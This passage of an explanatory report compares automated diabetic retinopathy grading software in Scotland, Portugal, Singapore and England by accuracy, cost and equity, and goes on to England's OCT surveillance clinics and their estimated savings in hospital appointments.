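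The estimate of 123 lost cases depends heavily on the human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, which the model set at 99.2%, the Grampian figure. If the true figure was 98%, each extra case found by hand would cost £3,834. If it was 97%, the software would be both cheaper and better. The Grampian estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 97.1% to 99.8%, so it was uncertain whether the software would lose any cases.

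The researchers also projected the consequences over 20 years and estimated that keeping human graders at level one would cost between £25,676 and £267,115 for each quality-adjusted life year gained (a year of life in full health). The NHS was then usually willing to pay £20,000 to £30,000. Scotland expected to pay no licence fee and could run the software for the whole country on one central server, advantages that other buyers might lack.

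### Why graders cannot recover a cleared case

The clearest evidence on how the software and the graders work together comes from 743 images that the Scottish programme used to test its graders. The images were chosen to include many difficult and referable cases, and a panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists decided the right answers by majority. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used these images to compare several kinds of grading. The UK National Screening Committee gives the counts in its 2026 review. Here a positive case is any image that shows disease, however mild, or is too poor to grade.

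| | Positive cases found | Missed | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGradingM alone | 542 of 583 | 41 | 61 of 160 | 93.0% | 61.9% |
| Final programme grade | 541 of 583 | 42 | 16 of 160 | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Human graders, tested individually | 35,443 of 36,985 | 1,542 | 2,338 of 9,458 | 95.8% | 75.3% |

The graders saw only the cases the software passed on to them, so they could correct its false positives but not its misses. False positives fell from 61 in the software's results to 16 in the final grades, while misses rose from 41 to 42.

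The same point can be put as two multiplications. Let S be the software's sensitivity, and h the share of the disease it flags that graders also recognise. Let F be the software's false-positive rate, and g the share of its false alarms that graders let through. Then

final sensitivity = S × h

final false-positive rate = F × g

Here h was 541/542 and g was 16/61. Perfect human graders would have eliminated the false positives, but sensitivity would have stayed at 93.0%. Since h can never be more than 1, the pathway's sensitivity can't exceed the software's. Each second or third human a hospital adds after the software raises specificity, but can lower sensitivity and never raise it.

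A programme could find more of the 41 missed cases by lowering the software's threshold, which would send more images to human graders, or by rechecking images the software cleared. A random recheck of 10%, as in England, would find about four of the 41. The next screening round gives another chance, although the same software may miss the same faint lesion again.

These counts are limited evidence. Some of the 41 may have had only mild retinopathy, and then the miss changed nothing for the patient. The study's data run from 2006 to 2016 and iGradingM was introduced in 2011, so humans alone may have given some of the final grades. If so, the near-identical numbers of misses are partly a coincidence. But the arithmetic still holds for any pathway in which people see only the flagged cases.

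The figures for human graders come from 46,443 individual test readings, about 62 for each image. At those rates, a typical grader would miss about 24 of the 583 positive cases, 17 fewer than iGradingM, and raise about 40 false alarms. The comparison is slightly biased in the humans' favour. They were taking a test, which may have made them more likely to flag a doubtful image, and in real screening some of the cases they found would be missed at later levels of grading.

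### The newer grader and the 2026 standards

Fleming, Mellor and colleagues also built a deep-learning replacement, which learned what disease looks like from a large collection of graded photographs instead of being given a list of lesions to search for. On the test images, it had better specificity than both iGradingM and the human graders when its sensitivity was matched to each.

The researchers then ran the new grader on about 950,000 screening episodes from 179,944 patients. It flagged 98.5% of referable cases and 96.6% of observable ones, and left 43.8% of episodes for people to read. In the audit of Glasgow and Fife, iGradingM had left 63.7%. The patients and photographs differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much work the new grader would save.

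The software being tested still cleared 348 referable cases out of 22,948, and no later grader could have caught them. The true number may be higher, because the study took the programme's routine final grade as correct, and from 2011 that grade depended partly on iGradingM. If both systems missed a patient's disease, the study counted the patient as healthy.

Scotland does not appear to have switched to the deep-learning grader. In March 2026 the UK National Screening Committee still described iGradingM as the software in use there. The committee left the deep-learning grader out of its main comparison because nobody sells it. Scotland's use of automated grading remains an exception in the UK.

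Healthcare Improvement Scotland published new standards for diabetic eye screening in February 2026. They never mention automated grading, but one sentence requires health boards to buy and maintain "image grading software", along with cameras and other equipment, according to national protocols. Staff who assess images must be trained and take part in an external quality scheme, which boards must use to monitor staff training and appraisal. The standards don't require anyone to measure how often the software wrongly clears a patient, but they leave the details to national protocols and performance indicators, which may require it.

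The standards also tell patients that their results "have been reviewed and assessed by appropriately trained staff". According to the committee's description of the pathway, this is untrue for patients whom iGradingM clears.

This kind of check matters more now than it did in 2011. One reassurance in the 2010 audit was that the next screening might catch a missed case of maculopathy. People at low risk now come back only every two years, so a mistaken all-clear can last twice as long.

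### Portugal's version

The Central Region of Portugal also began using software, Retmarker, as its first grader in 2011. Retmarker sorts patients into disease and no disease, and people at a central reading centre grade only the disease group. *Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in the Central Region of Portugal* (Ribeiro, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) covers the first 45,148 patients. About 71.5% of eyes had no retinopathy, and the software could have removed 48.4% of the human grading, somewhat more than iGradingM in either Scottish trial. The ceiling on sensitivity applies here too, and in a later test in London Retmarker flagged only 83.7% of referable cases. Its sensitivity in Portugal could be higher or lower, because the photographs and patients differ from London's.

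### Singapore's cheaper combination

Singapore has the second-largest national screening programme after those of the UK, according to *Teleophthalmology and retina*. Researchers there built a deep-learning system called SELENA+, short for Singapore Eye Lesion Analyser. Unlike iGradingM, it separates referable disease from everything milder.

Ting, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System for Diabetic Retinopathy*, fixed the threshold before the main test, using the training images to find the score that gave a sensitivity of about 90% for referable disease. On 14,880 patients from the national programme, sensitivity was 90.5% and specificity 91.6%. The system caught all the cases that threatened sight. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a review of such comparisons, notes that the system had higher sensitivity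 than human graders for those cases but lower specificity.

Setting the higher threshold leaves people far less to read but gives up Scotland's safety margin. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have referable disease, about the rate in Ting's test. SELENA+ would flag 27 of them and about 81 others, so people would review only 11% of patients. But the three patients it missed would all have needed a referral, whereas most of the patients iGradingM misses have only mild disease.

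*Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared human grading with two ways of using software, based on the real costs of screening 39,006 patients in Singapore in 2015. Human grading cost US$77 per patient per year. Software that referred patients directly to a specialist cost $66, and software followed by a human check of the flagged patients cost $62. By 2050, when Singapore expects to have a million people with diabetes, software with a human check would save about $15 million a year compared with human grading.

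Adding people to an automated system makes it cheaper because a specialist's appointment costs much more than a reading. In the example above, full automation sends 108 patients to a specialist, and 81 of them do not need to go. Having a person read those 108 cases first avoids up to 81 appointments, which saves money as long as a reading costs less than about three-quarters of an appointment. In the Scottish cost study, a level-two reading cost £1.05 and a hospital visit £65, far below that threshold.

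By the same arithmetic, the result could reverse if the software's specificity or the costs changed. At a specificity of 99.5%, the software would raise only about five false alarms per 1,000 patients, and people would read 32 sets of photographs to avoid five appointments. The combination would then be cheaper only if a reading cost less than about 15% of an appointment. It does at Scottish prices, but it might not in a small programme that had to keep trained graders on the payroll for a handful of cases a day. A high licence fee would make both uses of the software more expensive and could leave human grading the cheapest of the three options.

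Missed disease could also change the ranking. In a comparison of screening costs alone, a patient wrongly sent home looks like a saving, because nobody pays for the appointment. Human checkers will sometimes overrule the software when it is right. At Scottish prices, the human check saves roughly £5,200 per 1,000 patients. If checkers wrongly dismiss one of the 27 true cases, anyone who values avoiding one missed referable case at more than £5,200 should prefer to let the software refer patients directly. That would be a reasonable choice where there are enough specialists, but a long queue would strengthen the case for the human check.

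It is harder to establish how far Singapore has put the combination into practice. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review lists Scotland and Portugal, but not Singapore, as the places where software already does the primary grading. The review concentrated on countries with screening similar to the UK's, so the omission is only weak evidence that people still do the primary grading in Singapore.

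## England's test of eight systems and its accuracy targets

Scotland uses one system, chosen after trials against Scottish graders. England has several to choose from, so it needs a standard for how accurate the software must be. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compares eight systems on photographs of the same London patients. Three of the eight meet one British standard, and only one system, not among those three, meets another.

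### What each target protected

In the 1990s the British Diabetic Association (now Diabetes UK) proposed that screening for diabetic eye disease should reach a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 95%. Those numbers suit a test whose positive result sends the patient straight to an eye doctor. Among 1,000 people, 50 of them with referable disease, a test that just met both targets would miss 10 and send about 48 people to hospital unnecessarily. At a specificity of 80%, it would send 190 unnecessarily. The high specificity target protected clinics from these referrals. A sensitivity of 80% was presumably acceptable because the next yearly screening could catch missed cases.

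The current standard for human graders allows fewer misses but more false alarms. According to the UK National Screening Committee, a sensitivity for referable disease below 85% or a specificity below 80% triggers a warning. The specificity threshold is also meant to spare hospitals unnecessary referrals, but it can be lower because other graders check most of what a primary grader passes on. The standard has no separate figure for proliferative disease, so a grader could in principle stay above 85% sensitivity overall while missing many of the patients who most urgently need treatment.

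In 2025 a panel from several interested groups agreed a target product profile for the software, a list of what a product must do before the programme would consider it. Macdonald, Dinnes and colleagues, who planned the work, wanted to help developers build tools that serve patients, health services and staff. The profile has one essential accuracy requirement, that sensitivity to sight-threatening disease be no lower than in current practice. It gives no figure for specificity, which only has to be good enough to improve the service at an acceptable cost. Matching current practice on retinopathy of any severity is desirable but not essential. The profile therefore protects patients from losing out when software replaces a person, and leaves workload to a cost analysis.

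### The earlier studies and the 2021 decision

Adnan Tufail and colleagues published the first large English comparison in 2016, testing three systems against human graders. Two had acceptable sensitivity and cost less than human grading alone. The researchers later estimated that software could save the NHS £4 to £5 per person screened, or £8 million to £10 million a year if about two million people were screened.

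Macdonald and colleagues describe the two systems as cheaper but less effective, but that conclusion depends on how effectiveness is measured. The economic analysis counted how many patients got an "appropriate" result, meaning a true positive or a true negative. The software found about as much disease as the graders but raised many more false alarms, so it scored worse. This measure counts sending a healthy patient's photographs for a second look as just as bad as sending a sick patient home.

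*Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Heydon, Egan and colleagues, 2021) then tested a newer version of EyeArt, a system from the American company Eyenuk. The researchers ran it alongside ordinary care on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from North East London, South East London and Gloucestershire. EyeArt flagged all 290 episodes with pre-proliferative retinopathy and all 172 with proliferative retinopathy. It missed 17 of the 1,001 episodes with maculopathy and only mild retinopathy. People would still have had to read 15,091 episodes, just under half.

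The study's headline sensitivity of 95.7% looks low beside those counts because the researchers treated ungradable photographs as referable cases. Of EyeArt's 95 misses, 78 were photographs that humans had judged ungradable and the software had classified as clear. Without the ungradable photographs, sensitivity was 98.8%.

The UK National Screening Committee's first review of the subject came in November 2021. The reviewers found some systems accurate enough to do the first reading, and thought this version of EyeArt might be safe and better value than human readers. But they wanted more research before England adopted any system. No good study had compared patients' outcomes with and without the software, the cost analyses left out important factors, and the reviewers thought the social and ethical questions needed further work.

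In 2025, Macdonald and colleagues set out the evidence that would persuade the committee: accuracy figures from past photographs, broken down by ethnic group, age and sex, and then studies of how the systems affect workload and patients in live screening. They favoured having independent researchers test several systems on the same photographs, because companies' own studies and independent ones have produced different results.

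### Eight systems on the same photographs

Rudnicka and colleagues ran a test of that kind. They gave 25 companies 15 months to submit their software, and eight took part. Those that did not included the makers of IDx-DR, RetCAD and SELENA+, the owners of Scotland's grading software, and Google. The researchers suspect that some companies stayed away because they feared a poor result, in which case the eight systems may be better than the market as a whole.

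The software processed about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening encounters in North East London in 2021 and 2022. Of these encounters, 201,438 had complete grades. The companies could not see the human grades. The study had to be this large because proliferative disease is rare and the researchers wanted similarly precise estimates for White, Black and south Asian patients. A system "flagged" an encounter if it reported disease, could not assess the photographs or failed to process them.

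| System | Sensitivity for referable disease | Specificity | Share of encounters sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 39.9% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 32.7% |

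The human primary graders had a sensitivity of 94.6%, and the study does not give their specificity. The table's sensitivity and specificity figures exclude encounters that the human graders found ungradable, but the last column includes them.

Systems with high sensitivity mostly had low specificity, as one would expect if the companies had set their thresholds differently. DRISTi is an exception. It had lower sensitivity than EyeArt, OphtAI and EyeCheckup AI, yet it sent more encounters to humans than EyeArt or OphtAI, so it was a worse test than those two on these patients. Six of the eight systems also have a second approved threshold, which is meant for more severe disease and flags fewer encounters. The table therefore ranks each product at only one setting, and as in Karlsburg, another setting could change the order.

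### EyeArt, NEC and MONA per 1,000 encounters

Of every 1,000 encounters in the study, about 654 had no retinopathy, 197 had mild retinopathy without maculopathy, 121.5 had referable disease and 28 were ungradable. Referable disease was two and a half times as common as in Heydon's study, partly because the London data included patients already under closer surveillance. The next table applies the published rates for three of the systems to those 1,000 encounters.

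| | EyeArt | NEC | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referable disease, sent to a human | 119.3 | 119.9 | 102.3 |
| Referable disease, cleared | 2.2 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Mild retinopathy only, sent to a human | 166 | 190 | 87 |
| No retinopathy, sent to a human | 173 | 401 | 28 |
| Ungradable, sent to a human | 27 | 23 | 10 |
| Total sent to a human | 485 | 735 | 228 |

Choosing EyeArt over MONA gives people 257 more encounters to read and finds 17 more referable cases, or about 15 readings per extra case. Choosing NEC over EyeArt adds another 250 readings and finds 0.6 more cases, or roughly 400 readings per extra case. The Scottish cost study allowed £1.48 for a first reading, so an extra case costs about £22 in the first comparison and £600 in the second. Nearly all the extra cases are maculopathy with mild retinopathy, so £600 is harder to justify than it would be for urgent cases.

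The specificities look worse than they should because the study counts flags on mild retinopathy as false, even though a filter is meant to raise them. EyeArt raises 339 "false" flags per 1,000 encounters, and 166 of them are on eyes with mild disease. Its specificity is 60.2% when those flags count as false and 73.6% among people with no retinopathy. Three-quarters of MONA's "false" flags are on eyes with mild disease, and its specificity among people with no retinopathy is 95.7%. For NEC, the share is only about a third, so most of its false flags are on healthy eyes.

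The ungradable row is small but may be important. MONA cleared about 18 of the 28 encounters that human graders could not grade, while EyeArt cleared about one. In Karlsburg, almost half the patients whose eyes staff could not photograph had referable disease. MONA may be able to read some photographs that a person cannot, but the final grade for these encounters was "ungradable", so the comparison does not show whether MONA read them properly or just guessed.

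### How the rule decides the winner

| Rule | Systems that pass |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity for referable disease no lower than the primary grader's | EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI, NEC |
| Sensitivity at least 85% and specificity at least 80% | Remidio |
| Sensitivity at least 85%, any specificity | EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI, NEC, OphtAI, DRISTi, Remidio |
| Sensitivity at least 80% and specificity at least 95% | None |
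| Sensitivity for R2 and for R3 no lower than the primary grader's | All eight |

The committee's 2026 reviewers counted a system as no less sensitive than the graders if its 95% confidence interval overlapped or lay above theirs. The first rule is close to the essential requirement in the 2025 profile. The second rule is the warning level for human graders, and no system meets both.

The 80% specificity floor seems wrong for software at the front of the pathway, where false flags go to a grader rather than a hospital. Remidio's advantage under that rule is that it saves graders' time, but in exchange it clears about 16 referable cases per 1,000 encounters, compared with EyeArt's two. MONA saves even more time but misses the sensitivity target by less than one percentage point.

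A rule based on sensitivity alone has the opposite fault, because it ranks NEC first and would rank a program that flagged every photograph even higher. The profile avoids this by also requiring value for money, but no recent British study has estimated that for any of these systems. On the figures available, EyeArt looks like the strongest candidate, since it finds nearly as much disease as NEC with a third fewer readings. EyeCheckup AI also passes, but it finds less disease than EyeArt and sends more encounters to humans.

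### Which cases the software missed

Of the 24,479 referable cases in the study, 18,620 (76%) had maculopathy with only mild retinopathy. Each system's overall sensitivity therefore depends mostly on how well it detects these cases. The next table, calculated from the published percentages, shows roughly how many cases each system cleared.

| System | Mild retinopathy with maculopathy (of 18,620) | Pre-proliferative, R2 (of 3,881) | Proliferative, R3 (of 1,978) |
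|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 317 | 8 | 10 |
| EyeArt | 410 | 8 | 12 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 968 | 16 | 49 |
| OphtAI | 2,365 | 58 | 83 |
| DRISTi | 3,035 | 78 | 26 |
| Remidio | 3,072 | 43 | 57 |
| MONA | 3,743 | 62 | 63 |
| Retmarker | 3,817 | 128 | 45 |

Sensitivity varied more between systems for mild retinopathy with maculopathy (79.5% to 98.3%) than for pre-proliferative (96.7% to 99.8%) or proliferative disease (95.8% to 99.5%). The systems also rank differently depending on the severity of disease. EyeCheckup AI is 12 points more sensitive than Retmarker overall, yet it cleared slightly more patients with proliferative disease. DRISTi cleared about half as many proliferative cases as EyeCheckup AI, though it fails the rule that EyeCheckup AI passes. A programme whose priority is preventing blindness within the year could reasonably prefer DRISTi, even though EyeCheckup AI has the higher overall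 sensitivity.

Many of the missed cases of maculopathy were not urgent. Among 18,887 referable cases in patients who could still see well, each system cleared 5 to 24 whom the programme had referred urgently to an eye doctor and another 6 to 56 whom it had referred less urgently. Most of the other missed patients would have had new photographs within one, three or six months. Clearing them by mistake would make them wait one or two years instead, a serious delay if the maculopathy is getting worse.

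Screening programmes can close part of the gap without better software. English screeners already test how well each patient reads a letter chart, so Rudnicka and colleagues tried sending everyone with vision of 6/12 or worse to a human, whatever the software reported. (A person with 6/12 vision must stand at six metres to read what a person with normal sight reads at twelve.) The lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from 84% to 87%. The researchers call the increase in workload small, but the lowest share of encounters sent to humans rose from 23% to 35%, so the increase may not be small for a system like MONA, which sends few encounters to humans.

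### Was the comparison with graders fair?

The reference standard was the final human grade, which the committee's reviewers consider biased towards the primary graders because nobody rechecks most of the photographs those graders mark as normal.

Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier work in which human graders missed 2% to 4% of referable cases. If the final grades miss three in every 100 referable cases, and the primary graders had cleared all of those, the primary graders' true sensitivity would be about 91.8% instead of 94.6%. The effect on the software's figures would depend on how many of the missed cases it had flagged. The bias is probably modest. Heydon and colleagues report that when an expert reading centre rechecked the disputed grades in the 2016 study, the software's measured accuracy barely changed.

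Another, less noticed feature of the comparison works against the graders. The 94.6% counts a primary grader as right only if they called the eye referable, while a system is right if it reports any disease. But a primary grader who marks a true R2 as R1 has still sent the photographs to a second grader, which is all the software is asked to do. A fairer comparison would count every case the primary graders passed on. By the study's own figures, that was 99.4% of pre-proliferative and 98.4% of proliferative cases, compared with 95.4% and 95.8% under the stricter count.

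That weakens the finding that all eight systems did at least as well as people on serious disease. If one repeats the overlap test with the higher figures, DRISTi, MONA, OphtAI and Retmarker each fail on at least one of the two grades. EyeCheckup AI and Remidio pass, but their estimates for proliferative disease are lower than the graders'. EyeArt and NEC, the two most sensitive systems, still match or beat the graders on both grades.

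### Ethnic group and age

Software can perform worse on people from groups that are rare in its training data, and differences in retinal pigment can affect photograph quality. The next table gives each system's results for the three largest ethnic groups. The last three columns show how many patients without referable disease the system flagged.

| System | Sensitivity: White | Black | South Asian | Flagged without referable disease: White | Black | South Asian |
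|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
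| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

The human graders' sensitivity varied by less than two points between groups. DRISTi missed 16% of referable cases among Black patients and 9% among White patients, but it also produced far more false positives among White patients. Its scores may run higher for White patients, which would make a single threshold for everyone act like a lower threshold for them. Retmarker shows the same pattern. OphtAI's gap seems to have a different cause, because its sensitivity was five points lower for Black patients than for White patients, while its false positives were about equally common in all three groups.

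Nearly all of this variation was in mild retinopathy with maculopathy. For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, a system's sensitivity typically differed by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups, so the researchers concluded that the systems perform equitably on serious disease. EyeArt has no shortfall in sensitivity, but it would send almost half of the Black patients without referable disease to a human grader. This mainly takes up graders' time, unless knowing about the flag leads them to see disease that is not there.

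Age made a larger difference. MONA found 90.2% of referable cases in patients under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, whose cataracts and small pupils lead to poor photographs. Human graders also did worse with older patients, but their sensitivity never fell below 92%. EyeArt still found 97.5% of referable cases in the oldest group, but it also flagged 56% of the patients in that group who had no referable disease.

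### The 2026 review and the proposed evaluation

In 2024 the committee received a new proposal to replace England's primary grader with software. Its reviewers, who reported in March 2026, found 72 papers on accuracy and gave most weight to seven. They considered the London study the largest and most relevant. They concluded that some but not all systems met the committee's accuracy criteria. They also concluded that the criteria on patient benefit and cost had not been met, because they found no suitable trial and no British cost study published since 2020.

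Trials may never produce the kind of evidence the criteria require. British screening misses few serious cases and the disease progresses slowly, so a trial that counted people who went blind would probably be too small to show a difference. The reviewers suggest comparing accuracy may be a reasonable compromise.

They recommend an evaluation in working screening services, using only systems that match the primary graders on referable disease and show no ethnic or age bias. Of the eight tested in London, EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC meet these criteria. The software could replace the primary grader or filter photographs before a primary grader sees them. Screening centres could recheck more than 10% of the photographs the software clears, at least at first, and would report results separately by centre, age, sex and ethnic group.

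The reviewers also want monitoring to continue after each software update. In the two EyeArt studies in North East London, version 2.1 flagged 92% of encounters with mild retinopathy and no maculopathy, and version 3.0 flagged 84.5%. The patients and years differed, so the update may not explain the whole change, but nobody could assume that the older version's results applied to the newer one.

The largest unknown is how second graders will react when software sends them more photographs. Judging by the final grades in London, second graders there now see about 374 sets per 1,000 encounters, including the 10% recheck of normal ones. They would see about 536 if EyeArt replaced the primary grader, and about 760 with NEC. In either case, people would do far fewer readings in total, because the 1,000 first readings would disappear, but the more experienced staff would do the remaining work,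 and many more of the photographs they saw would be healthy. Using the software as a filter before primary grading would avoid this, since primary graders would remove most of the false flags, but it would save fewer readings. In the 2016 study, replacing the primary grader was better value than using the software as a filter.

The software's advantage could disappear if the second graders missed slightly more disease. If they recognise 99% of the referable disease that EyeArt flags, the two steps together find 97.2% of all referable disease. If long runs of healthy eyes made the graders less attentive and they recognised only 96%, the two steps would find 94.3%.

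The nearest thing to evidence comes from a hospital in Navarre, Spain, where four family doctors began to see a program's recommendation before they graded each set of photographs. When the program recommended no referral, all four nearly always agreed. When it recommended one, their agreement ranged from 0.23 for one doctor to 0.87 for another. The doctors sent 13% fewer patients to the next level of grading than before, but the share of patients who ended up having an eye examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%. The doctors may have chosen better whom to send on, but the study had no comparison group and its period included the pandemic. Their job also differed from that of the people who do second grading in England, who would receive only the photographs that software had flagged and a sample of the rest.

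The UK National Screening Committee put the review out for comment in May 2026 and accepted responses until 3 August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It promised to consider them before issuing an updated recommendation. The reviewers asked for a live evaluation rather than national adoption, so even a favourable recommendation would presumably begin with a few screening centres.

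## How England relieved its hospital eye clinics

About three-quarters of the referable cases in the London study had maculopathy with only mild retinopathy, which graders write as R1M1. Until 2015 the English programme recommended sending every such patient to hospital. *Cost-effectiveness of digital surveillance clinics with optical coherence tomography* (Leal, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than a quarter of patients referred with maculopathy needed treatment. England has since added a clinic with a better test between screening and hospital. It also now screens its lowest-risk patients half as often.

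### What a flat photograph cannot show

The treatable part of maculopathy is macular oedema, a swelling caused by fluid leaking from damaged blood vessels. Laser treatment or injections help when the swelling is large or close to the centre of the macula, but do little for milder swelling. The swelling thickens the retina, and an ordinary photograph can't measure that thickness.

Graders therefore look for signs that tend to accompany swelling. They give an M1 for fatty deposits close to the fovea (the centre of the macula) or for a large enough group of deposits elsewhere in the macula. A microaneurysm or haemorrhage near the fovea also counts as M1, but only if vision in that eye is 6/12 or worse.

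Mackenzie, Schmermer and colleagues (2011) point out in *SDOCT Imaging to Identify Macular Pathology in Patients Diagnosed with Diabetic Maculopathy* that many people with these signs have no swelling, while some people with swelling have good vision and no visible signs. Pairs of photographs taken from slightly different angles would show depth, but the programme judged them too expensive and unreliable for mass screening.

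Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light waves to build a three-dimensional image of the retina, so a grader can see how thick the retina is. Mackenzie and colleagues used a machine that took less than a minute per eye. The table shows where patients in three places went after a scan. The Irish figures come from *Evaluating the OCT Pathway in the Irish Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2025), a poster by NEC, a supplier.

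| | South-west London, 2008–09 | Gloucestershire, 2012–14 | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 311 | 628 | 14,448 |
| Sent to hospital | 46% | 16% | 7% |
| Kept under review in the scan clinic | 46% | 66% | 77% |
| Returned to ordinary screening | 8% | 19% | 14% |

The London clinic sent anyone with definite swelling to hospital, even at a very early stage, which probably explains much of its higher figure. The Irish clinics also saw patients repeatedly, so their figures don't describe a first scan.

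In all three places, the scan kept at least half the patients out of hospital, but few of them were found to be free of disease. Most of the Gloucestershire patients stayed under review, though in a cheaper clinic.

Only 18 of the 639 Gloucestershire patients with scan results had treatment. Sending all of them to hospital would have meant about 35 referrals for each person treated. The scan reduced that to five or six.

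In London, EyeArt wrongly cleared about 410 R1M1 cases and MONA about 3,743. If 2.8% of them needed treatment, as in Gloucestershire, EyeArt would have missed about 12 patients who needed treatment and MONA about 105. These are rough guesses, because the London patients included people already under surveillance and treatment has changed since 2014. Still, a missed M1 seems to be a much smaller error on average than the word "referable" suggests.

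Other countries that grade maculopathy from flat photographs have the same problem. *Fundamental principles of an effective diabetic retinopathy screening program* cites a Hong Kong study in which 86.6% of the people flagged for macular oedema did not have a thickened macula. In Scotland, most people referred for maculopathy later return to screening, so the cohort study *Use of personalised risk-based screening schedules to optimise workload and sojourn time* counts a referral as real disease only if the patient did not return.

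### The clinic in between

The screening service runs the surveillance clinics itself. These clinics see patients with lower-risk pre-proliferative disease (R2L), treated and stable proliferative disease (R3S) or lower-risk maculopathy. Patients usually return every three, six, nine or twelve months, according to Public Health England.

A patient with higher-risk maculopathy goes directly to hospital, because waiting for a scan would delay treatment. The official guidance, *Optical coherence tomography (OCT) in diabetic eye screening (DES) surveillance clinics*, defines the condition narrowly: the deposits must cover more than half the area of the optic disc and lie within one disc diameter of the fovea, and the eye's vision must have dropped to 6/12.

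Everyone else with M1 has new photographs and a scan, which two qualified graders should normally read. What happens next depends on both:

| Scan result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Negative, no M1 signs and at most mild retinopathy | Ordinary screening in 12 months |
| Negative, but M1 signs still present | Stay in surveillance |
| Borderline, such as small cysts that leave the shape of the fovea unchanged | Stay in surveillance |
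| Positive, but below the level for treatment | Stay in surveillance |
| Positive, at the level for treatment or heading there | Hospital |

So even a better test needs a threshold. Local services set their own threshold for treatment, partly because different makes of scanner give different thickness readings. Two people with the same swelling could therefore get different treatment decisions in different counties.

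The programme also changed which patients with pre-proliferative disease (R2) it sends to hospital. Before 2015, it referred all of them. From 2015, the doctor in charge of a local service could keep some in surveillance, and the later split into R2L and R2H replaced that discretion with a written rule. A patient is now graded R2H if they have any of three signs: more than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in each of the four quarters of the retina, beaded veins in two quarters, or a moderate amount of abnormal small vessels in one. R2 patients with none of these signs stay in surveillance, even if they have heavy bleeding in three quarters.

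The surveillance clinic makes up for the higher hospital threshold by seeing these patients more often, since the change would be risky if they went back to yearly screening. It first takes extra pictures of the outer retina, in case the two standard ones missed something worse. The programme quotes an 11.3% yearly risk of proliferative disease for moderate cases. At that rate, about 6% would reach that stage within six months and 3% within three.

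The official documents are not fully consistent on this. Under the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's definitions, updated in December 2025, patients with R2L stay in surveillance, but under a Public Health England flowchart last updated in April 2025, anyone found to have R2 in an OCT clinic goes to hospital. A service that followed the flowchart would lose part of the benefit of the split.

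In Karlsburg a hospital could only refer a patient or clear them. A surveillance clinic adds a third option for people at intermediate risk, much like the new photographs in the example of Chow's rule. It works because someone sees those patients again soon.

### Where the 120,000 appointments came from

NHS England's *Digital eye screening for people with diabetes could save hundreds of thousands* (November 2024) announced that OCT in surveillance clinics "could save up to 120,000 hospital appointments a year". About 60,000 people would have scans in places such as larger GP practices, community hospitals and mobile vans. The announcement does not explain the estimate.

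Others repeated the number with more certainty. The UK National Screening Committee's *Using OCT eye scans in post screening pathway* (2024) said the change would save "an estimated 120,000" appointments once the national rollout was complete, which it expected by October 2025. By April 2026, The Ophthalmologist was reporting that the change was already avoiding roughly 120,000 appointments a year. It also cites the same NHS announcement for a saving of £76 per patient. That figure matches the result of Leal and colleagues but does not appear in the announcement.

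The estimate works out at exactly two appointments per person, so NHS England may have assumed that everybody would be seen every six months.

The Gloucestershire data allow a rough check. If patients who left surveillance after their first scan made one visit each, the 628 patients made about 850 visits in a year. Since 98 went on to hospital anyway, about 750 hospital visits were avoided, or 1.2 per person. For 60,000 people that would be about 72,000 a year. The true figure could be higher if clinics now see people more often, or lower because nearly a third of services already offered OCT before the rollout, so some of the saving may not be new. Either figure is a small share of the 7.5 million outpatient appointments that NHS eye departments provide each year (1.6% for 120,000 and about 1% for 72,000).

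The financial saving is also less certain than it looks. Leal and colleagues estimated that a year of assessment and surveillance costs £101 per patient in the OCT clinic and £177 in hospital. They assumed that both places would make the same decisions and see patients equally often, so the £76 saving comes essentially from the lower price per visit. If hospitals had discharged people after one reassuring visit, the saving would have been £41.

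The new clinics also need staff. The Association of Optometrists (AOP), in *NHS to deliver OCT scans in the community* (2024), called it "disappointing" that optometrists were unlikely to be involved. The screening services that do the work can also run short of capacity. Inspectors who visited a service for about 94,500 people in June 2025 found that it could not offer routine appointments when they were due, according to NHS England's *Screening quality assurance visit report*. The service had met six of the 13 national standards that the inspectors could measure.

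### How long patients wait

*NHS Diabetic eye screening pathway standards from 1st October 2024* counts waiting time from the day of the photographs:

| Result | Referral sent within | Patient seen within |
|---|---|---|
| R3A (urgent) | 2 weeks | 6 weeks, in hospital |
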